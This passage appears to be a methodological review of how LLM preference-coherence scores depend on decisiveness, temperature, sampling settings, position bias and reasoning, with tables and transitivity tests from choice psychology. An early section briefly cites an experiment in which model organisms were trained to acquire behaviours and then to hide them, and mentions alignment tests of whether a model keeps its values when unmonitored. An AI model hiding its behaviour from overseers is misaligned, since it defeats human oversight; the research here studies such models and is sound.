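| Qwen3-14B, four behaviours | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, four behaviours | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one behaviour | 67.7 | 56.8 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, five false facts | 65.3 | 30.6 | 60.1 |

Direct fine-tuning on the four behaviours moved the average fitted choice from an 83–17 split to 67–33 for Qwen3-14B, and from 92–8 to 71–29 for Llama-3.3-70B. The paper describes this shift as a loss of preference coherence and cites earlier work in which fine-tuning commonly lowered the same measure. It suggests that training on documents interferes with what the model learned in post-training. If post-training made the model's choices more decisive, this interference could bring them closer to even without changing the ranking.

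A fall in μ-decisiveness could also mean that the ranking itself has broken down, and the measure can't distinguish the two cases. For example, if a chooser tosses a coin for every pair, all its choice probabilities are 50%, so the best-fitting utilities are equal and its μ-decisiveness is zero.

Another chooser might arrange 499 options in a circle and always pick each option over the next 249 clockwise. Every option then wins 249 comparisons and loses 249, so the best-fitting utilities are again equal and μ-decisiveness is again zero. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish this chooser, which is completely decisive but thoroughly circular, from the coin-tosser, which has no preferences.

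| Chooser | Sharpness of recorded choices | μ-decisiveness | Average cycle probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Circle of 499 options | 100 | 0 | 25% |
| Ranking with near-certain choices | near 100 | near 100 | near 0% |

Reporting the sharpness of the recorded choices next to μ-decisiveness would separate the first two rows. The average cycle probability does not separate them because it is 25% for both. Every triple has a 25% chance of forming a cycle for the coin-tosser, while for the circular chooser a quarter of triples always form one and the rest never do.

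A position habit would lower μ-decisiveness too. The study randomizes the order of the two items in each pair, so if a model always answered "A", each item would win about half the time. If training on documents strengthened such a habit, μ-decisiveness would fall even with no change in the model's underlying preferences. The paper notes that its confidence intervals do not correct for order effects.

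In practice, a decisive chooser without a ranking should be expected to score above zero. The study uses 12,500 comparisons, so each item appears in about 50. Some items will win more of these than others by luck, and the fitted utilities will reflect that. If every answer were certain but arbitrary, and there were no penalty on large utilities, the expected score would be about 16. In one experiment, the researchers post-trained Qwen3-14B on 200,000 examples, and the four resulting models scored between 11 and 18. Scores that low are weak evidence of any ranking, so the differences between those models are hard to interpret.

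### Cycles in the fine-tuned models

The appendix of *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* also reports an average cycle probability for Qwen3-14B, using the two-product formula for three options. Some of the models went through a second stage of training that taught them to hide the behaviour, using either supervised fine-tuning or KTO, which trains on responses labelled as good or bad. All scores for trained models are averages over the four behaviours.

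| Qwen3-14B | μ-decisiveness | Cycle probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on documents | 65.3 | 11.6% |
| Direct fine-tuning | 33.4 | 18.0% |
| Direct, then KTO | 37.5 | 17.2% |
| Direct, then supervised fine-tuning | 45.9 | 17.2% |
| Grafting | 44.5 | 13.5% |
| Grafting, then KTO | 44.9 | 14.5% |
| Grafting, then supervised fine-tuning | 47.7 | 16.7% |

The average cycle probability rose from 11.6% to 18.0% after direct fine-tuning, which two very different explanations could account for. If a model has a perfect ranking of three evenly spaced items and picks the better of two neighbours 75% of the time, its cycle probability is about 11.6%. If that 75% drops to 66%, the cycle probability rises to about 18.0%, with no change in the ranking. Alternatively, the model's choices could be near-certain throughout, but arbitrary on some triples and consistently ranked on the others. The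 arbitrary share would then have to rise from 46% to 72%. A mixture of the two explanations would also fit the averages.

These rates are also not comparable with the 2.5% that *Utility Engineering* reports for GPT-4o, because the newer study uses triples of adjacent items in the fitted ranking, where cycles are most common.

Grafting avoided 35% of the fall in μ-decisiveness that direct fine-tuning caused, but 70% of the rise in cycle probability. The two measures can even imply opposite changes in coherence. When the researchers gave the grafted models supervised fine-tuning, μ-decisiveness rose from 44.5 to 47.7, which would normally count as an improvement, but cycle probability also rose, from 13.5% to 16.7%. The change in μ-decisiveness is small compared with the variation between the four behaviours, so it may be due to chance.

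Llama-3.3-70B had the largest fall in μ-decisiveness, from 84.8 to 41.6. The summary of its results does not include a cycle probability, so the fall could reflect choice probabilities closer to even, more circular choices or a stronger tendency to choose options by their position.

The method of reading answers may also contribute. The researchers rescale the probabilities of the two possible answers to sum to one, even if the model would probably have written something else. They checked this method on a different set of questions, about whether people, companies and objects were real. In the original Qwen3-14B, the two answers together had a median probability below 5% for four of the seven wordings.

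They then sampled replies and had another language model judge them. Direct fine-tuning reduced the gap between Qwen's belief in real and fictional entities from 84.8 to 38.7 percentage points when measured by token probabilities, and from about 99 to 68 when measured by sampled replies. Both methods showed damage, but token probabilities made it look larger. The preference questions may be less vulnerable to this problem if most of the probability falls on "A" and "B", but checking this would require a comparison with sampled letters.

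### Decisiveness as completeness

There is a good case for counting decisiveness as part of coherence. A utility function requires preferences to be complete as well as transitive, and if a model splits evenly on almost every pair, the researcher learns very little about how it ranks the options. This is why Mazeika and colleagues treat average confidence as a sign of completeness.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* adds that training may legitimately change what a model prefers, but that how consistently the model expresses its preferences is a separate matter. It argues that specific preferences stop being meaningful as choices approach chance. If a model organism picks an outcome 52% of the time before an intervention and 49% afterwards, researchers are unlikely to learn anything about its values from the reversal.

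μ-decisiveness also detects changes that ordinary benchmarks miss. After training on documents, the directly fine-tuned and grafted versions of Llama-3.3-70B had almost the same average score on tests of capability and tool use, at 72.7 and 72.8. Their μ-decisiveness was 41.6 and 73.3. Whatever the cause, a difference that large is a good reason to investigate before using the model in another experiment.

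The main objection is that indifference satisfies completeness. A chooser who is indifferent between all 500 outcomes doesn't contradict itself. Its preferences are complete and transitive, and they can be represented by a utility function that gives every outcome the same number.

Two options are incomparable for someone who can't rank them but doesn't regard them as equally good, as may happen with a career in law and a career in music. Incomparability, unlike indifference, violates completeness, and Mazeika and colleagues mention that such "preferential gaps" are possible. A single utility function can't represent preferences with gaps, but the preferences a person does have can still be transitive, and so contain no cycles.

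In a forced choice, either indifference or incomparability could produce a 50% split. The usual way to distinguish them is to improve one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between the two careers should choose law if the lawyer's salary rises by $100 a year. If the careers are incomparable, the raise probably won't decide the choice. For a language model whose answers vary, the corresponding test is whether the choice probability moves away from 50% as one option improves, or stays there over a wide range of improvements.

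Order averaging can produce a false positive on this test. The model in the earlier table, with its strong lean towards "A", would choose $3,000 over the car 48% of the time and $5,000 over the car 51% of the time. The extra $2,000 barely changes the result, so the model seems to have a preferential gap even though its ranking is complete. Without the lean, it would choose $3,000 5% of the time and $5,000 90% of the time. GPT-4o's answers in the real example can't show whether it was indifferent, had a gap or was leaning towards a letter, because there were no sums between $1,000 and $3,000 or between $3,000 and $10,000.

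A model can become less decisive and still behave more consistently in other ways, so it matters whether a decisiveness score is called "coherence". *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* also tested grafting on Nemotron Super, a model with 120 billion parameters, using documents about the values an AI should have. After supervised fine-tuning, the grafted model averaged 98 on tests of alignment, which included keeping to its values under pressure and when nobody was monitoring it. The control model, trained without those documents, averaged 93. The grafted model's μ-decisiveness was 54, compared with 62 for the control. Calling the lower score a loss of coherence would imply that the model's values had become less orderly, when it may only have become less certain about choices among 500 mostly unrelated items.

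## How temperature and sampling change the scores

Researchers can make a model's choices more or less deterministic without training it. The temperature they set, the number of answers they sample per pair, and their rule for discarding unlikely tokens can each change the coherence score of the same model.

### Temperature as the size of the noise

The proof by Buchanan and Foster that sampling amounts to adding noise to utilities takes only a few steps. Give each token a total equal to its logit plus τ times a random number, and pick the token with the highest total. The random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value below t is exp(−exp(−t)). Hold the random number for "A" fixed, and the chance that "A" beats every other token is a product of such terms. Averaging that product over all possible values of the random number gives:

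P("A") = exp( u("A") / τ ) / sum over all tokens j of exp( u(j) / τ )

Here u is the logit, so this is the rule language models use to sample. Buchanan and Foster call the model's own constant κ, so the scale s from the first section is κ/τ. Doubling both κ and τ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so a researcher can infer only the ratio from choices alone, but can recover κ if τ is known.

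Two models at the same temperature can differ greatly in sharpness because κ differs. In Buchanan and Foster's investment task, the estimate of κ was 1.482 for Gemma 4 (31B) and 0.039 for Llama 3.1 (8B), both at a temperature of 1. A unit of value in this task is roughly a percentage point of return after a deduction for risk. If one portfolio is worth five units more than another, these estimates imply that Gemma picks it 99.9% of the time and Llama 55%. Llama would need a temperature of about 0.026 to match Gemma's sharpness at a temperature of 1.

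κ also depends on the questions. For the main estimates, Buchanan and Foster picked pairs of portfolios with large, varied differences. When they drew pairs at random instead, κ rose for all seven open-weight models, from 1.48 to 2.03 in Gemma's case. The log-odds probably grow less than proportionally as options get further apart, in which case no single scale describes a model across all its choices.

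### Six tests of rationality

Buchanan and Foster tested seven open-weight and five proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The portfolios had expected returns of 2% to 18% and standard deviations of 10% to 55%. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning.

| Test | What it checks | Range of scores | Depends on temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The answer is one of the letters on offer | 0.758–1.000 | Yes |
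| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally likely choices | 0.000–0.836 | Yes |
| Monotonicity | The model favours higher return with lower risk | 1.000 | No |
| Transitivity | The third choice fits the ranking implied by the first two | 0.957–1.000, with one exception | No |
| Continuity | Indifference occurs somewhere between a better and a worse portfolio | 1.000 | No |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | A third, plainly worse option leaves the log-odds unchanged | 0.122–0.920 | Yes |

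The transitivity range comes from Buchanan and Foster's text, but their table of results lists Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.857. That score is based on 25 sampled answers per question, so sampling noise may have caused some of the failures of transitivity. For the open-weight models, they read the logits directly, which rules out sampling noise. Qwen3 (8B) scored 0.957, so 4.3% of the triples that counted were genuinely circular after correction for position. Only triples whose first two choices form a chain count, and random choices would score about 0.5.

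Monotonicity, transitivity and continuity depend only on which option is more likely, so temperature can't change them when the probabilities are known exactly. Reflexivity and independence depend on the size of the log-odds. If g is the gap in logits between two labels for the same portfolio, the reflexivity score is:

reflexivity = 2 / ( 1 + exp( |g| / τ ) )

With a gap of 1, the score is 0.54 at a temperature of 1 and 0.24 at a temperature of 0.5. Sharper choices therefore lower this score, but usually improve cycle rates and utility fits. The independence score has the same form, but uses the shift in log-odds instead of g.

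Gemma 4 had the largest κ and the lowest scores on both tests (0.000 and 0.122), while Llama 3.1 (8B) had the smallest κ and the highest scores (0.836 and 0.920). Buchanan and Foster suggest that sensitivity to position causes both kinds of failure, but a difference in scale would also produce this pattern.

Their fine-tuning experiments give a rough idea of how much scale contributes. Three copies of Llama 3.1 (8B) were trained towards the same nearly risk-neutral preference, with κ targets of 1, 2 and 4, and had independence scores of 0.948, 0.857 and 0.496. If the larger κ had only multiplied the shifts seen at κ = 1, the last two scores would have been about 0.90 and 0.80, so the third option also swayed the κ = 4 copy more relative to its scale.

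The copy with κ = 1 shows a real improvement over the original Llama. Reflexivity rose from 0.836 to 0.994 and independence from 0.920 to 0.948, even though the copy's κ was about 26 times larger, which on its own would have lowered both scores. The training penalised differences between the two orders and changes caused by a third option.

### Temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, a model gives the same answer whether it assigns an option a probability of 51% or 99.99%, so its answers show which option it prefers but not how strongly. Twenty answers to the same prompt are also identical, and treating them as independent observations makes the data look far more certain than they are.

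*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites Miller's warning that lowering the temperature may only shift variation within questions to variation between them, or may bias the result. In Miller's true/false example, the variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4 and the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4. The variances fit a set of questions whose probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and temperature zero turns each probability into 0 or 1. The expected scores require a different set, such as one with probabilities spread evenly from 1/3 to 1. Three-quarters of those probabilities are above one half, so the model gets 75% of the questions right at temperature zero, compared with 67% at a temperature of 1.

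If a model picks the environmental option 55% of the time in each of a hundred pairs, it will pick that option in all hundred at temperature zero. A reader who sees only the second result would mistake a slight preference for a fixed one.

Real systems also vary a little at temperature zero. *GYROval* quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that identical inputs may produce different outputs. It also reports a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which a large open-weight model gave 80 different completions in 1,000 runs. The completions differed because of how the server grouped requests into batches. When the company used software whose calculations do not depend on the batch, all 1,000 completions were identical.

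In longer outputs the variation may not matter. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 at temperature zero produced 6 to 11 versions of the code per experiment, but every version was correct, and they differed only in details such as variable names and comments. A single-letter answer has fewer places where variation can enter, but a change of letter reverses the recorded preference.

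*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) traces the variation to the token probabilities, which fluctuate from run to run and can change order. According to *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, the variation that remains at temperature zero affects only the few items on which the model is almost evenly split between the options. If the log-odds of a choice average 0.05 and fluctuate with a standard deviation of 0.1, the model picks the favoured option 51% of the time at a temperature of 1 and in about 69% of runs at temperature zero. The second figure depends on the server's fluctuations as well as on the preference.

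PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents* compares single answers at temperature zero with repeated sampling at 0.7 on one model, GPT-4o-mini. The model chose actions in five kinds of office task, such as routing a support ticket or screening a job applicant. There were 250 combinations of case and system prompt, each with 15 menus of two or three actions. At temperature zero, a single strict ranking explained all 15 choices in 74% to 92% of combinations, depending on the task. At 0.7, with 20 answers per menu, the pass rate was 20 to 30 percentage points lower in most tasks. PrefGraph concludes that repeated sampling reveals inconsistencies that single answers miss.

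That comparison is weaker than it looks because the pass rates come from different tests. The second test checks whether the frequencies fit some mixture of rankings, which is a looser requirement because a single ranking counts as a mixture. A drop in the pass rate could mean the model behaves differently at temperature 0.7, but it could also come from sampling error in the frequencies if the test doesn't allow enough for it.

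### The number of answers per pair

When a researcher samples only a few answers per question, the model's choices look sharper than they are. A single answer, for instance, always gives a recorded probability of 0 or 1. The table shows the sharpness a researcher should expect to record.

| True choice probability | 1 answer | 10 answers | 20 answers | 100 answers | True sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
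| 50% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 62% | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 99% | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The error is largest for flat models, which choose the two options in a pair about equally often, so small samples understate the difference between flat and sharp models. A study that uses ten answers per pair would also report a different sharpness for the same flat model than a study that uses twenty.

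Extra answers are most useful on pairs close to indifference. Buchanan and Foster show that the information one answer gives about the log-odds is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing a given option. This product is 0.25 for an even choice and about 0.01 at 99%, so estimating the log-odds as precisely for the 99% choice takes about 25 times as many answers. They recommend asking a broad set of questions first, then spending the remaining answers on the close pairs.

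### Truncation

Top-p sampling discards unlikely tokens before drawing one. The software ranks the tokens by probability, adds up the probabilities from the top, and discards the remaining tokens once the total reaches a threshold. AWS's *Request and Response* describes this procedure for Claude models on Amazon's Bedrock service. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, so setting k to 1 has the same effect as temperature zero.

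In a forced choice, truncation can remove the rarer answer. With a top-p of 0.9, a model that would pick "A" 89% of the time without truncation still picks "B" 11% of the time. If it would pick "A" 91% of the time, "A" alone reaches the threshold, so "B" is never sampled and the recorded probability of "A" becomes 100%.

Cycles can disappear in the same way. If three ranked options have log-odds of 1.5 between neighbours and 3 between the first and last, single answers form a cycle 6.3% of the time under full sampling and 3.3% with a top-p of 0.9. If the log-odds are 2.5 and 5, the preferred option in every pair has a probability above 0.9, so truncation makes it the only possible answer and the cycle rate drops from 1.1% to exactly zero. The fitted utilities then have no upper limit either, because every answer is unanimous. Buchanan and Foster set top-p to 1 because any truncation changes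 the choice probabilities, so they no longer match the logits.

### Reading token probabilities

Anyone who can run an open-weight model can read the logits of "A" and "B" after a single pass and calculate the choice probability without sampling error. No further passes are needed to find the probabilities at other temperatures, because dividing the same log-odds by 0.5 or 2 gives the log-odds at that temperature.

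The method has two practical difficulties. First, a vocabulary usually contains several versions of each letter, such as "A" with and without a leading space, so Buchanan and Foster added up the probabilities of each letter's versions. Second, the model may put some of its probability on tokens other than the two letters. Llama 3.1 (70B) put about a quarter there. Rescaling the two letters' probabilities to sum to one assumes that replies beginning in some other way would have split between the options in the same proportions. Sampled data depend on the same assumption if the researcher discards replies that don't fit the format.

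Access to these settings has narrowed. On GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, temperature, top-p and token probabilities are available only with reasoning switched off. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users report getting an error when they request token probabilities from reasoning models, although one user still obtained some from GPT-5.1. In another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, users report that gpt-5-nano accepts only the default temperature of 1, while gpt-5-chat-latest accepts other values.

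Anthropic has gradually restricted control over sampling. Claude Opus 4.1 accepts a temperature or a top-p value but not both, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes* for August 2025. Claude Opus 4.7 accepts neither, and AI Beat (2026) reports that any value other than the default causes an error. The same request may produce no error through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers. OpenRouter ignores these parameters for Opus 4.7, and its guide to Claude Sonnet 5 also lists them as ignored. A researcher who requests temperature zero for either model through OpenRouter would get answers sampled at the provider's default and might report the wrong setting.

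A fixed default temperature removes one difference between studies, but κ still varies from model to model. It also prevents researchers from checking whether a proprietary model's score would change at a different temperature.

### Models that reason before answering

When a model writes out its reasoning first, the reasoning usually ends in a conclusion, and the final letter follows from it almost with certainty. Most of the variation lies between one piece of reasoning and the next. The overall choice probability is an average:

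p(x over y) = average over reasoning traces of p(x over y, given the trace)

Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning traces end in favour of x and 40% in favour of y, and the answer letter matches the trace's conclusion 99% of the time. The model then picks x about 60% of the time, so its sharpness is about 0.20. Reading the token probabilities at the end of any one trace would give 0.98. Sampling the answer letter twenty times from that trace would give almost the same wrong figure, so each recorded answer needs its own reasoning trace.

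When a model reasons before answering, temperature also no longer simply divides the log-odds, because it applies to every token of the reasoning. Changing the temperature can even reverse a preference. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model begins by discussing cost 40% of the time, safety 30% and fairness 30%. It answers "A" when it begins with cost and "B" otherwise, so it answers "B" 60% of the time. At temperature zero, it always begins with cost and therefore always answers "A".

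Buchanan and Foster asked four small open-weight models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The position bias in the table is the extra log-odds of choosing the first option. Dividing it by κ gives its size in units of utility.

| Model | κ, direct answer | κ, with reasoning | Position bias / κ, direct | Position bias / κ, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.039 | 0.182 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
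| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.098 | 0.237 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.249 | 0.260 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 0.311 | 0.608 | 1.0 | −1.9 |

Reasoning made the choices sharper in all four models, though barely in Gemma's case. If the estimates used logits read after a single trace, part of the increase would come from the model conditioning on the conclusion it had just written. The position bias grew even relative to κ, so the sharper choices were also more affected by position. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the written reasoning may rationalise the bias instead of correcting it. Results from four small models on one task can't show whether larger reasoning models behave the same way.

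### Temperature and order averaging

A model's tendency to favour one letter interacts with temperature in a way that a single scale factor would not capture. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, the log-odds of choosing x over y are +3 when x comes first and −2 when it comes second. Researchers who sample answers usually average the two choice probabilities. For most of their tests, Buchanan and Foster instead averaged the log-odds, which gives +0.5 in this example.

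| Temperature | x first | x second | Averaging probabilities | Averaging log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 27% | 54% | 56% |
| 1 | 95% | 12% | 54% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 1.8% | 51% | 73% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

As the temperature approaches zero, averaging probabilities gives exact indifference when the habit is stronger than the preference, while the other method gives a fully certain preference for x. Averaging probabilities sharpens a pair only when the preference is stronger than the habit. A lower temperature can therefore sharpen the easy pairs on a list and flatten the close ones, whereas changing s cannot do both at once.

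To measure how often position bias determines the choice, Buchanan and Foster counted the pairs on which an open-weight model preferred the same position after the two portfolios were swapped. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons that traded higher return against higher risk, and in 42% of those designed to have equal utility. At temperature zero, averaging the probabilities across the two orders would turn every pair with an unchanged position into a tie.

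Averaging log-odds and averaging probabilities suit different cases. Averaging log-odds removes a position bias that adds a constant amount in both orders, but it needs token probabilities or answers that vary across samples. Buchanan and Foster also found that the position bias in several models changed with the returns and risks on offer. If a model picks the same letter in both orders because it is indifferent, averaging the probabilities describes its preferences better.

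### The temperature check in Utility Engineering

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their choice of temperature mattered by refitting the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini at different temperatures. The utility means correlated above 0.99. They concluded that the number of samples affects the estimates more than temperature does, which seems right for the utilities. But the high correlations don't show that the coherence scores are stable, because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the utilities.

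The table uses the three ranked options from the earlier section on cycles, with log-odds of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 at a temperature of 1. It assumes one answer per pair.

| Temperature | Correlation with utilities at temperature 1 | Sharpness | Cycle rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 23.9% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 20.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 12.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.009% |

The correlation is perfect in every row, while the cycle rate ranges from close to the rate for random choices to almost zero. The published check is good evidence that the two models rank outcomes in nearly the same order at different temperatures, with similar relative spacing. To test whether the scores depend on temperature, the researchers would have had to report average confidence, cycle probability and held-out accuracy at each setting.

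GPT-4o's scores might still have changed less than those of smaller models. Halving the temperature moves a 99% choice only to 99.99%, but it moves a 62% choice to 73%. A check on two fairly decisive models is therefore weak evidence about the less decisive models at the other end of the trend.

### Repeated prompts and varied prompts

Asking the same question again measures how variable the answer is for one wording. It can't show whether another wording would have produced a different preference. If a researcher uses m wordings and collects k answers to each, the average choice probability has a variance of:

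variance = V(between wordings) / m + V(within a wording) / (m × k)

More repeats of the same wording shrink only the second term, which is already small in a near-deterministic model. Suppose a model picks x 99% of the time under half of all possible wordings and 1% of the time under the other half. Twenty answers to one wording would estimate the overall probability with a standard error of 0.49, and would almost certainly look like a strong preference. One answer to each of twenty wordings would reduce the standard error to 0.11.

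Buchanan and Foster tested three prompts and found that small changes in wording or layout can affect the scores. One alternative to the main prompt set out the options more compactly, and the other replaced some words with neutral synonyms. Gemma 2 scored 0.986 on transitivity with the main prompt, 0.951 with the compact one and 0.890 with the synonyms. That range is wider than the range across the seven open-weight models on the main prompt. Ministral's reflexivity rose from 0.088 to 0.725 with the compact prompt, and its estimated risk aversion fell by more than half.

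PrefGraph similarly found that answers varied over 20 repeats for only 8% to 12% of menus, but that adding an option could reverse GPT-4o-mini's choice. In one case, the model preferred a phone screen to putting an applicant on hold, but chose the hold once rejection was also available. Repeating the questions would have reproduced this contradiction, as PrefGraph notes, because it came from the change in menu, not from random variation.

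Rewording a question may change its meaning, as in the dispute over the exchange rates in *Utility Engineering*. Swapping the order of the options or labeling them "X" and "Y" instead of "A" and "B" is safer because neither alters the outcomes. Researchers who vary the wording should check that the meaning stays the same and report how much the answers differ between wordings, since a 50% average could come from an indifferent model or from opposite, near-certain answers to two prompts.

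### What a study should report

To make a coherence score interpretable, a study should give the exact model version, provider, temperature and any truncation, and confirm that the provider applied those settings. It should state how many answers it collected for each pair, order and wording, and whether the model reasoned separately for each answer. It should also say how it handled ties, refusals and replies that weren't one of the option letters, and whether it averaged probabilities or log-odds across the two orders.

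The most useful thing a study can add is its raw data, with separate counts for each order of the options. Other researchers can then calculate sharpness and see which pairs were decided by the model's habit of picking one letter. For open-weight models, publishing the logits of both letters would also let them recompute every score for direct answers at any temperature. A study that can't release its data can at least report sharpness next to each coherence score and repeat the main result at a second temperature where the provider allows it.

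## Telling noise from intransitivity

Psychologists and economists had to separate noisy choices from circular preferences long before language models existed, because people's answers vary too. Their tests use choice probabilities instead of single answers, and some give the same result however close to deterministic the choices are.

### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) uses an example from a snack experiment in which participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time.

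If a chooser picks x over y and y over z at least half the time each, then weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity each set a minimum for how often the chooser must pick x over z. The weak and strong conditions are the ones from the section on cycles, and the moderate condition falls between them.

| Condition | Minimum for p(x over z) | Minimum for KitKat over fruit snacks | Result at 61% |
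|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | ½ | 50% | Passes |
| Moderate | min( p(x over y), p(y over z) ) | 58% | Passes |
| Strong | max( p(x over y), p(y over z) ) | 84% | Fails |

The weak condition only requires the majority choices to form a ranking, while the strong condition also requires choices to become more certain as options get further apart in that ranking. In the snack data, M&M's beat fruit snacks, but fruit snacks are chosen over KitKat more often (39%) than M&M's are (16%). *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites a proof by Tversky and Russo that the strong condition is equivalent to ruling out reversals of this kind. It also cites a review that found little evidence that people violate the weak condition but plenty that they violate the strong one. Failing the strong condition therefore doesn't show that a chooser lacks a ranking.

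Amos Tversky looked for genuinely circular preferences in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). In one of his sets of gambles, the chance of winning rose in equal steps from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Someone who ignores small differences in probability will pick the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles. When comparing the first and last gambles, the same person may find the difference in probability too large to ignore and pick the better chance. This rule produces a cycle that persists however often the researcher repeats the questions.

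Iverson and Falmagne (1985) treated weak transitivity as a statistical hypothesis, because observed choice frequencies can violate it by chance even when the true choice probabilities satisfy it. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) tested a different model, in which a person's ranking may change between choices but is always transitive. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, applied both approaches to data from an earlier study. They argued that that study's "index of intransitivity" was not based on any model of how people choose.

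### Choosers with more than one ranking

In the mixture model, the chooser draws a ranking at random before each choice and follows it exactly. The choice probability is therefore the combined probability of all the rankings that put x above y:

p(x over y) = sum of the probabilities of rankings with x above y

Si shows that four rankings reproduce the snack data. The order is KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks in 58% of choices; fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's in 23%; fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat in 16%; and KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's in 3%. These could be four groups of people with fixed rankings, or one person whose ranking varies from day to day.

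A mixture of transitive rankings must satisfy the following inequality for any three options:

p(x over y) + p(y over z) − p(x over z) ≤ 1

With up to five options, this condition is also sufficient, so some mixture of rankings will fit any probabilities that satisfy it. The sum for the snacks is 0.81. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied this test to patients with damage to part of the frontal lobe, who chose 15 times between each pair of five items. Their choices varied but remained transitive.

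*Do large language models rank moral values?* shows with two examples that neither the mixture model nor weak transitivity implies the other. Probabilities of 60%, 60% and 40% for x over y, y over z and x over z fit a mixture but form a majority cycle. Probabilities of 100%, 100% and 50% satisfy weak transitivity but fit no mixture, because a chooser who always ranks x above y and y above z must always rank x above z.

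### Why rescaling doesn't change the result

Suppose we replace every choice probability p with h(p), where h is strictly increasing and treats the two options alike, so that h(1 − p) = 1 − h(p). Then h leaves one half unchanged and keeps the probabilities in the same order. The weak, moderate and strong conditions depend only on how the probabilities compare with one half and with each other, so the change doesn't affect whether each condition holds.

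Raising the scale s or lowering the temperature multiplies all the log-odds by the same positive number, which is a rescaling of this kind. The 62% model and the 99% model therefore pass all three conditions, while a model with a majority cycle fails the weak condition at any sharpness. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* applies the same conditions to worms choosing between odours, and points out that a disadvantage of such tests is that they ignore how strong a preference is.

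The mixture model doesn't have this invariance. Probabilities of 60%, 60% and 40% satisfy its inequality, since 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8, but multiplying the log-odds by ten raises the sum to 1.95, which violates it. Choices always fit a mixture if they are flattened enough, because the sum approaches 0.5 as every probability approaches 50%.

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) checked this experimentally in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*. They gave 20 open-weight base and chat models five sets of five gambles similar to Tversky's. They presented each set in six formats and read the choice probabilities at ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. The number of sets that satisfied weak transitivity did not change systematically with temperature. The average number that fit a mixture rose from 25.2 out of 30 at the lowest temperature to 28.1 at the highest.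 Song and colleagues attribute this rise to choices moving closer to coin tosses, not to better preferences.

They explain the stable result by noting that weak transitivity is the least demanding of their conditions, but there is a stronger reason. They averaged each pair's probabilities over the two orders of presentation. An option's average is above one half exactly when its log-odds in the two orders have a positive sum, and dividing both by the temperature can't change the sign of that sum. Temperature therefore can't affect the result, apart from rounding. This argument covers weak transitivity with two orders, but averaging can change the result for strong transitivity, or for weak transitivity with more than two prompts.

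Song and colleagues also tested stricter conditions with fixed thresholds of 75% and 90%. After averaging over order, only two models satisfied these in any of the 30 cases, and their counts fell as temperature rose. A fixed threshold above one half reintroduces the confound, since a model can cross it by choosing more deterministically.

The violations of weak transitivity can't be sampling noise, because Song and colleagues calculated the probabilities directly. Majority cycles appeared in 330 of 6,000 triples (5.5%) at a temperature of 1, far below the 25% expected of arbitrary choices. Of these cycles, 222 followed Tversky's pattern and 108 ran in the opposite direction. Qwen 3 (30B) produced 54 of the 222. Some models may therefore follow a rule like the one Tversky proposed, though the study measured only their choices, not how they made them.

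### The limit with near-certain choices

If every recorded frequency is 0 or 1, the three conditions become identical. A chooser who always picks x over y and y over z satisfies all three by always picking x over z and violates all three otherwise. Strong transitivity then holds whenever the choices contain no cycle, so the test can no longer detect violations that don't involve a cycle.

The table shows how this happens gradually by multiplying all three log-odds in the snack data by the same factor. The shortfall is how far the preference for KitKat over fruit snacks falls below the minimum for strong transitivity. The last column gives the chance that twenty independent answers would all favour KitKat over fruit snacks.

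| Log-odds multiplied by | KitKat over M&M's | M&M's over fruit snacks | KitKat over fruit snacks | Shortfall | Chance of 20 identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0% | 58.0% | 61.0% | 23.0 points | below 0.01% |
| 2 | 96.5% | 65.6% | 71.0% | 25.5 points | 0.1% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 83.4% | 90.3% | 9.6 points | 13% |
| 10 | above 99.99% | 96.2% | 98.9% | 1.1 points | 80% |

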